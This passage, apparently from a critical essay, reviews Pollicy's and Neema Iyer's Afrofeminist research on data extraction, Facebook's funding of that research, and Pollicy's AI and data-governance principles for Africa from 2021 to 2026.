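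In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, Iyer compared the rising importance of data to that of South African diamonds in the 1860s. The comparison fails in one respect, because a company can copy data and leave the original behind. Africans still lose control over the data and a share of the profits, but they lose the use of the data only when companies keep it secret, which is another complaint in the report.

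African companies extract data too. SafeBoda, a Ugandan motorcycle taxi app, gave customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and phone details to CleverTap, an American analytics firm. In early 2021, Uganda's information technology authority found that SafeBoda had done this without customers' consent. In March, Iyer and colleagues wrote that SafeBoda had "sold" the data, although the newspaper article they cited used only the phrase "illegally shared" in its headline. In June, Iyer and colleagues used the word "shared" and added that the authority had later cleared SafeBoda of wrongdoing and that the company had changed its privacy policy, but they cited no source for the clearance. Pollicy's later account is more careful, but it makes SafeBoda a weaker example of extraction.

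States also collect data for their own purposes. The March report repeats allegations that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped government officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents the officials had chosen as targets.

The June report anticipates much of this objection. It says that local companies copy extractive methods to stay competitive or because they don't understand the harm, and that foreign companies partner with governments. It blames weak regulation throughout. Some governments have loosened labour laws to attract outsourcing work, and Kenya set up a data commissioner without enough independence. The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection had only 8 of the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect. Colonial rule also depended on local intermediaries, so the involvement of African elites does not refute the comparison.

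If a Norwegian lender and a Ugandan taxi app can both misuse customers' data, weak law is a better explanation than foreign ownership. Foreign ownership matters more to where the profits go and who writes the rules. When a lender harasses a Kenyan borrower's phone contacts, the borrower needs a regulator that will punish any lender, local or foreign. Colonial history is more relevant to the separate task of taxing foreign platforms properly or making them answer to African users.

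Iyer proposed digital sovereignty as a remedy, telling Stanford HAI that Africa urgently needed control over its own digital infrastructure, data and technology. But Jani (2026), a Georgetown University scholar who usually publishes as Bulelani Jili, drew on research in Kenya to argue in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* that pursuing it can deepen dependence. Kenya's programmes to train workers in AI and data science, for example, bring global technology firms into public institutions and prepare people mostly for low-paid work such as labelling data. Chinese firms build much of the infrastructure and American firms control most of the platforms, so a trained workforce does not by itself give Kenya control of either.

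Jani largely agrees with Pollicy's diagnosis, but adds that African states are not simply victims, because they negotiate over these systems and help shape them. His criticism applies most directly to the report's proposals for training and for technology companies to open African offices, both of which could create jobs without changing ownership. It applies less to the report's recommendations for stronger unions and for African countries to bargain together over trade and tax.

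### Facebook as funder and target

Pollicy states that Facebook "supported and commissioned" *Afrofeminist Data Futures*. Pollicy's later project page, *Afro Feminist Data Futures*, lists the partner as Meta, the company's current name. Iyer told Digital Earth that the funding was odd, but that she had always wanted to work on the topic. Pollicy also had outside support for *Automated Imperialism*, which it acknowledged with a logo on the title page, but it did not name the funder in the text.

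In June 2021, the month that report came out, Facebook announced a group of women's safety advisers in *Partnering With Experts to Promote Women’s Safety* (2021), with Iyer as the member from Uganda. The Daily Monitor reported that the group had 12 members, whom Facebook would consult on new features, products, policies and rules for users. Iyer thought Pollicy's feminist research had probably earned her the place, and said such boards needed more representation.

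Iyer criticised Facebook despite the money and the seat. The report it funded lists it among the Western firms that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. It also quotes a participant who doubted whether such companies should be collecting data for Black and brown women at all, which challenges the premise of the commission. The June report is harsher. It says that when the murder of the singer Hachalu Hundessa set off deadly unrest in Ethiopia in 2020, Facebook had no full-time staff there and had not published its rules in any of the country's widely spoken languages. It adds that Facebook compensated content moderators in the United States for psychological harm but offered nothing to those elsewhere. In 2022 Iyer told Stanford HAI that Meta's moderators in Kenya were "underpaid, inhumanely treated".

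Facebook's influence is easier to see in the question it paid Pollicy to answer. The project was meant to advise technology companies on sharing their non-commercial data, so it assumed they would keep holding it. Several of the March report's recommendations ask companies to hire feminists, listen to them, and pay for training and research. These requests are reasonable, but Pollicy could expect to benefit from them. In ICTworks, Pollicy listed its own Data Ladies programme among the training schemes that had made significant progress.

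Iyer was open about the connection, and her author biography at Quartz mentions both the extractivism report and her Facebook role. As an adviser, she could press the company for changes that she could only recommend in a report, and Facebook benefited from having a known critic among its advisers. Meta's *Women's Safety Partners*, an undated list of current advisers who meet quarterly, still includes Iyer under Pollicy's name. Another version, Meta's *Women's safety*, names both Iyer and her colleague Irene Mwendwa in the entry.

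## 2022–2026: principles for governing data and AI

In 2021 Pollicy described how companies and governments misused data about African women, and from 2022 it tried to set out what they should do instead. Its staff and partners produced principles for AI, a handbook for regulators, a manifesto and a framework for data governance. Colleagues wrote the principles, the handbook and the framework, and Iyer reviewed them. She gave her own opinions on AI mostly in essays, interviews and panels.

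### Iyer's views on AI

In an early Goethe-Institut essay, *What does the future of feminist AI look like?*, Iyer complained that African governments were buying AI systems from foreign vendors under "murky procurement contracting", with little information about how the algorithms worked. She wanted feminist groups to help set the rules before a government bought a system, because protest usually came too late. She made the same case in a podcast interview, Mackereth's *Neema Iyer on Afrofeminist Approaches to AI Governance and Policy*, saying that there was not much AI in Africa yet, so Africans could still decide what they wanted from it. She proposed auditing each system every year for its effects on women and minority groups.

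Iyer may have been too hopeful about how much time Africa had before AI caused harm there. She told the podcast that Africa was not yet seeing the discrimination and surveillance that AI had caused elsewhere, but her essay cites facial recognition in Zimbabwe and Uganda, predatory lending apps in Kenya and discriminatory biometric identity systems. She also admitted that it was odd to study AI's effects on women when many of them were offline and "we actually don't really have any data on most of these people". For the same reason, a yearly audit would find harm to a system's users more easily than harm to women the system had never recorded.

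In 2022 Iyer became one of the first senior fellows in trustworthy AI at the Mozilla Foundation. Her project was again on online gender-based violence, this time in Kenya, Uganda, South Africa and Senegal. It covered each country's laws and how platforms handled complaints. Pollicy completed it under another Mozilla fellow, Amber Sinha, who also co-wrote Pollicy's AI principles.

### The AI principles and the handbook

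Pollicy consulted on its AI framework in late 2022 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, in a session titled *Afro feminist AI governance challenges and lessons* (IGF, 2022). The consultation led to a background paper, *Principles of Afro-feminist AI Data* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023). Pollicy researcher Bobina Zulfa had conceived the paper with her colleague Favour Borokini. The research programme AI4D lists Zulfa and Borokini as the authors, but the paper credits the writing to Sinha and Zulfa.

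Sinha and Zulfa start from eight case studies. One concerns Uganda's national identity card, which people need for healthcare, welfare payments and SIM cards, but which women are less likely than men to have. Another concerns period-tracking apps that pass intimate data to advertisers. They also criticise the idea that privacy ends when a person enters a public space. They argue that privacy belongs to the person wherever she is, so a woman who posts her photograph online has not agreed to harassment.

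Their demands come under six headings:

- **Intersectionality.** Policymakers should define harm together with the people affected. For gig work, they would interview workers first and build their categories of harm from the answers.
- **Marginality.** Governments should regulate automated decisions, because a borrower whom software turns down often can't learn why or appeal. Developers should also support more languages.
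- **Risk and impact assessment.** Governments should assess a system before they deploy it and at intervals afterwards, with a commission of different interest groups to guide the work.
- **Trust.** People should oversee automated decisions in areas such as health and crime prediction, and the organisations that build or use a system should be liable for it.
- **Ethics.** African values should shape the rules from the start. The main example is Ubuntu, the idea that a person exists through others, which the authors take to imply communal ownership of data.
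- **Data justice.** Bodies such as data trusts, which manage data on behalf of a group, should spread the profits beyond large platforms and governments.

Communal ownership is hard to reconcile with Pollicy's earlier demand that women have full control over their personal data. A village could vote to share its health records with a company even if one woman in it refuses. Sinha and Zulfa want collective and individual rights to harmonize but give no rule for cases where they conflict. This gap is serious because Iyer and colleagues warned in 2021 that families and communities monitor women.

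The companion handbook, *Towards Afro-feminist AI* (Sinha and Zulfa, 2023), is more practical. It sorts AI systems by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

| Expected harm | Examples | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and severe | Predictive policing, credit rating or predicting school dropouts with incomplete data and no thorough impact assessment | Ban until the developers fix the problems |
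| Unlikely but severe | Flood or crop-price forecasts based on good data | State-run human rights impact assessment |
| Likely but mild | Pilots with unsettled methods; traffic management | Strong redress, with compensation even for a single victim |
| Unlikely and mild | Well-tested systems that do not directly affect rights | Light regulation and industry codes |

Sinha and Zulfa would forbid deployment if nobody can reasonably estimate the harm. That rule is hard to reconcile with their lenient treatment of pilots, which are often run to find out what the harm might be.

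The handbook adds two requirements that a legislature could adopt. An opaque system would have to give a human supervisor enough information to check its conclusion by ordinary methods, so that a loan officer, for instance, could reassess a refusal. Public bodies would have an equality duty, which would oblige them to work against discrimination without waiting for a complaint. The handbook's regulatory scheme builds on Sinha's earlier research on emerging economies in general, so its most enforceable parts do not depend on Afrofeminist theory. The theory contributes more on who defines harm and who sits on the panel that buys the system.

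Sinha and Zulfa open the handbook by calling fears of human extinction from AI "over-inflated" and a distraction from present dangers. They cite a survey in which half of more than 700 researchers put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but don't examine the researchers' reasons. Their proposals don't depend on dismissing these fears, since a scoring system can harm a borrower today whether or not later systems endanger everyone, and a government can regulate both kinds of system.

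### A manifesto and a new director

On 12 and 13 July 2023, Pollicy brought together 25 feminist activists, legal scholars, academics and human rights defenders. It drew on their views for its *Afro-Feminist Data Futures Manifesto* (2023), a list of ten declarations for that year's DataFest Africa in Nairobi.

Several declarations restate the 2021 findings as demands. The signatories want research designed with the women it concerns, affordable internet access, more women in decision-making, and flexible long-term funding from donors. They reject using personal data for profit or manipulation, and policies that treat all women as having the same needs. They also commit to joy and healing as forms of resistance, to building a wider movement, and to preserving Black feminists' stories.

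Two declarations are poorly worded. One is headed "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!", although its text condemns the exploitation of communities' data and asks governments to invest in data centres on the continent. That is close to the digital sovereignty Iyer had called for a year earlier. The other demands "immediate punishment" for online abusers and does not mention a fair hearing. Ugandan feminists already had reason to be careful about asking for faster punishment, because Stella Nyanzi had been imprisoned for cyber harassment over her posts about Uganda's president.

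Irene Mwendwa became Pollicy's executive director on 1 August 2023, less than three weeks after the meeting. She is a legal professional who has worked on elections, technology and digital inclusion, according to Open Government Partnership's *Irene Mwendwa*. Iyer announced that she would stay on in a "small and distant" role as an adviser and board member. She wrote in *Building Democracies, Not Dictatorships* (2024) that the handover had taken a year and a half.

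### *Unlocking the power in gender data*

*Unlocking the power in gender data* (Bobina, 2024), published under Mwendwa, is Pollicy's fullest statement on data governance. Zulfa wrote it, this time under the name Bobina, and Iyer was one of seven reviewers. The researchers held 12 interviews and four focus groups in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia with policymakers, regulators, lawyers, journalists, human rights defenders and people in business.

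Bobina acknowledges that most of these respondents knew little about gender data or data governance. She relied heavily on published work to fill the gaps and warns against generalising from the interviews. The respondents' lack of knowledge is itself a finding, since many of them worked in policy, law or the media. But it means the framework comes mainly from feminist theory, and the interviews illustrate it.

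All four countries studied had data protection laws, but none had explicit rules on online gender-based violence. The agencies in charge of data protection lacked money, independence and staff who understood data, and their powers overlapped with those of ministries. A Ghanaian interviewee had found little or nothing in national policies about breaking down data by sex, which made it impossible to check whether a programme had reached as many women as men. A Kenyan who took part in treaty negotiations reported doubts about open data, because foreign firms could build products from data African governments published and sell them back to those governments.

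#### What laws modelled on the GDPR leave out

Respondents also criticized their countries for copying the European Union's 2016 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One Kenyan interviewee said governments short of time or resources, or eager to attract investment, tend to adopt foreign rules without asking whether they suit the country.

The GDPR and similar laws protect people who can be identified from the data. Bobina argues that this leaves a gap, which includes data with indirect identifiers and pseudonymised, anonymised and aggregated data. She overstates the gap, because the GDPR covers indirect identification and generally treats pseudonymised records as personal if someone can link them back to a person. Anonymised and aggregated data do largely fall outside the GDPR.

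Such data can still hurt people. Suppose a phone company sells hourly counts of handsets in each street, with no names or phone numbers. The police could use the counts to find a bar where trans people meet, and raid it. No customer could complain that the company had disclosed her personal data, even though the sale had harmed the whole group. A law based on individual rights has trouble addressing this kind of harm, which Bobina's framework is meant to take into account.

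#### The six pillars

Bobina's first pillar, **data justice**, requires those who hold data to recognise and redress past and present harm, as well as to treat everyone fairly from now on. If a lender's records reflect decades in which women could not own land, for example, applying one formula to all borrowers would preserve the old disadvantage.

**Data literacy** means that citizens and policymakers understand data well enough to influence how others use it. Bobina treats this as a foundation for the other principles, which is reasonable given how little her respondents knew.

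The third pillar is **situatedness and women's embodied knowledge**. On this view, all knowledge comes from someone in a particular place and body, and people misread data when they forget who produced it and how. Someone reading a clinic's attendance figures might conclude that women don't want a service, when the women could explain that the waiting room is unsafe.

**Decoloniality** concerns which knowledge has authority. Bobina wants institutions to stop treating Western methods as the standard and to prioritize local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge. She adds that any way of producing knowledge must allow for error and correction.

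Under **legal plurality**, the state would recognise community systems of justice alongside its courts. Women have historically had poor access to lawyers, and Bobina expects community justice to be cheaper, quicker and more familiar. The handbook gives the related example of Rwanda's gacaca hearings, where communities tried suspects after the 1994 genocide and sought reconciliation. This pillar is the riskiest because the people who run a community forum may be the same men who decide whether a woman can join a focus group, and because a village hearing has little power over a telecom company.

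The last pillar, feminist movement building, is a call for others to fund and listen to feminist organisations, which would then press governments and companies to account for their use of data. Bobina concedes that these organisations are falling behind in data and technical skills.

#### An illustration: the Zambian mobile money breach

A Zambian interviewee told the researchers that one of the country's main mobile money operators had recently suffered a data breach. Zambia had a data protection law and regulators, but the people dealing with the breach felt "like we were making up things as we go", because nobody had written procedures for handling one. Bobina does not name the operator or say what data leaked.

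In a hypothetical example that is not from her report, the breach exposes customers' names, phone numbers and payment histories, and one customer has been saving money without her husband's knowledge.

| Pillar | What it could require after the breach |
|---|---|
| Data justice | The operator compensates customers for all the harm, including violence at home, and checks whether earlier failures hit the same groups |
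| Data literacy | Customers get a recorded message in their own language explaining what leaked and what to do; regulators' staff get training |
| Situated and embodied knowledge | Investigators ask women customers what the leak meant for them before deciding how serious it was |
| Decoloniality | The regulator tests imported procedures against local habits, such as sharing a phone, and revises them if they fail |
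| Legal plurality | A customer can take a small claim to a community forum and appeal to a court |
| Feminist movement building | Women's groups receive money to support victims and take part in the public review |

A conventional investigation might record the woman's loss as zero, because nobody took money from her account. An investigation based on the pillars would recognize her injury. In the case of the shared phone, it might also prevent further harm, since a text message about the leak could reveal the account to her husband.

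#### Values without enforcers

The table also shows that the six pillars don't cover what the Zambian officials needed to know: whom to notify, how soon, and who was in charge. The GDPR does better, because it normally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. Nearly every duty in the table is an inference from a value that Bobina names. She assigns few duties herself and designates no body to enforce them.

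Bobina presents the pillars as a way to provoke thought about data governance, and her closing pages, "From principle to practice", list the outcomes she hopes for. Companies would find and reduce the harm their data systems might cause, with more protection for groups at risk. Firms and governments that profit from data would invest in the communities it came from. The people who hold data would negotiate with the people it describes, using agreed terms that include Indigenous ones. Policymakers would give more weight to expertise on gender.

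The first of these comes closest to a legal duty, but Bobina sets no deadline or penalty and names no regulator to check compliance, so her answer meets only part of the objection. The handbook would help a legislator more because it includes bans, assessments and an equality duty. Bobina's own interviews also suggest that new principles are not the most urgent need in these four countries, where regulators lack the money and independence to apply existing laws.

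#### A narrower definition of gender

Bobina defines gender as socially constructed but says the paper will use a "binary approach", without giving a reason. The 2021 research had stressed data's risks to trans and queer people, and the July 2023 manifesto refers to gender-nonconforming people. The choice also conflicts with data feminism, which Bobina draws on and which asks researchers to question binaries. In practice, after a breach like the one in Zambia, an inquiry that sorted victims into women and men could miss a trans customer whose payment history had revealed her identity to her family.

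### Seeking influence at the African Union

In February 2024, the African Union's Executive Council told its commission to speed up work on a continental AI strategy. The commission held online consultations from 19 to 24 April and closed its comment form on the 25th. Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and Kristophina Shilongo protested in an open letter to the union's leaders. They asked for full participation in the coming summit, a commitment from member states to carry out the union's existing data policy framework, and better ways for civil society to work with it. About 45 organisations and individuals signed the letter.

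They submitted the letter on 22 July. The union had already endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July, according to Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad*. Some signatories asked the organisers for a copy of the adopted text. When Shilongo and her co-authors wrote about the letter, they had received no reply.

According to the University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*, Zulfa later criticised the strategy's focus on "development and prosperity" and the forecast that AI would add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. She thought it more valuable to give African workers a say in how developers build AI for their jobs.

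### The Kigali summit and after

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. The summit produced an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence that aims to raise $60 billion, according to *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* by CIPESA, a digital policy organisation that works in eastern and southern Africa. Pollicy's *Beyond the Global AI Summit on Africa* welcomed the event as a much-needed chance to rethink AI as a means to fairer development.

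Pollicy also helped write a more critical joint statement with partners including Mozilla and CIPESA. According to CIPESA's *Making AI More Participatory and Inclusive for the Benefit of All Africans* (2025), the partners applauded the summit but said decision-making still lacked some critical voices. They called for decent AI jobs, public participation in governing AI, and money for inclusive development. The statement, which had 25 signatories by August, sets priorities but no targets by which to judge a government. Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher, went further in *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025). She argued that the summit had suggested AI was a cure for many of the continent's problems, and that hype should not distract governments from other development needs.

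At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Iyer said that AI was "already undermining governance in Africa" through automated disinformation and surveillance. The moderator mistakenly introduced her as Pollicy's executive director, and she said she was studying for a PhD. She called for mandatory public interest assessments before and during the use of any AI system (IGF, *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, 2025). This was a firmer demand than the yearly audits she had suggested earlier, because an assessment before deployment could stop a purchase. She also wanted civil society to take part in procurement, track who funds AI in Africa, and record its benefits as well as its harms, and she urged Africans to build their own AI products.

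Pollicy has since moved further into labour and the arts. The recent work it lists includes "Fair Digital Kazi", a manifesto on the future of African technology and data workers, and lessons on data governance from West Africa. In April 2026, it published a zine featuring its Afrofeminist Data Museums, a multisensory exhibition on gender data, AI and patriarchal power. Pollicy had launched the exhibition at DataFest Africa.

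There is little evidence that governments have adopted Pollicy's principles. Its staff do reach lawmakers. According to the IGF, Rachel Magege of Pollicy spoke alongside a Kenyan senator at a 2025 session for African parliamentarians. Stimson Center's *Needs and Wants* notes that Rwanda and Kenya have moved towards inclusive AI strategies, but that does not establish that Pollicy influenced them. On collective data rights, the African Union influenced Pollicy, since the handbook cites the Union's data policy framework as already encouraging them.

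Two academic papers share concerns with Pollicy's principles, though the researchers could have arrived at those concerns independently. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) proposed adding principles on consent and environmental impact to their original seven. In *African Data Ethics*, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) set out a framework for Black decolonial data science.
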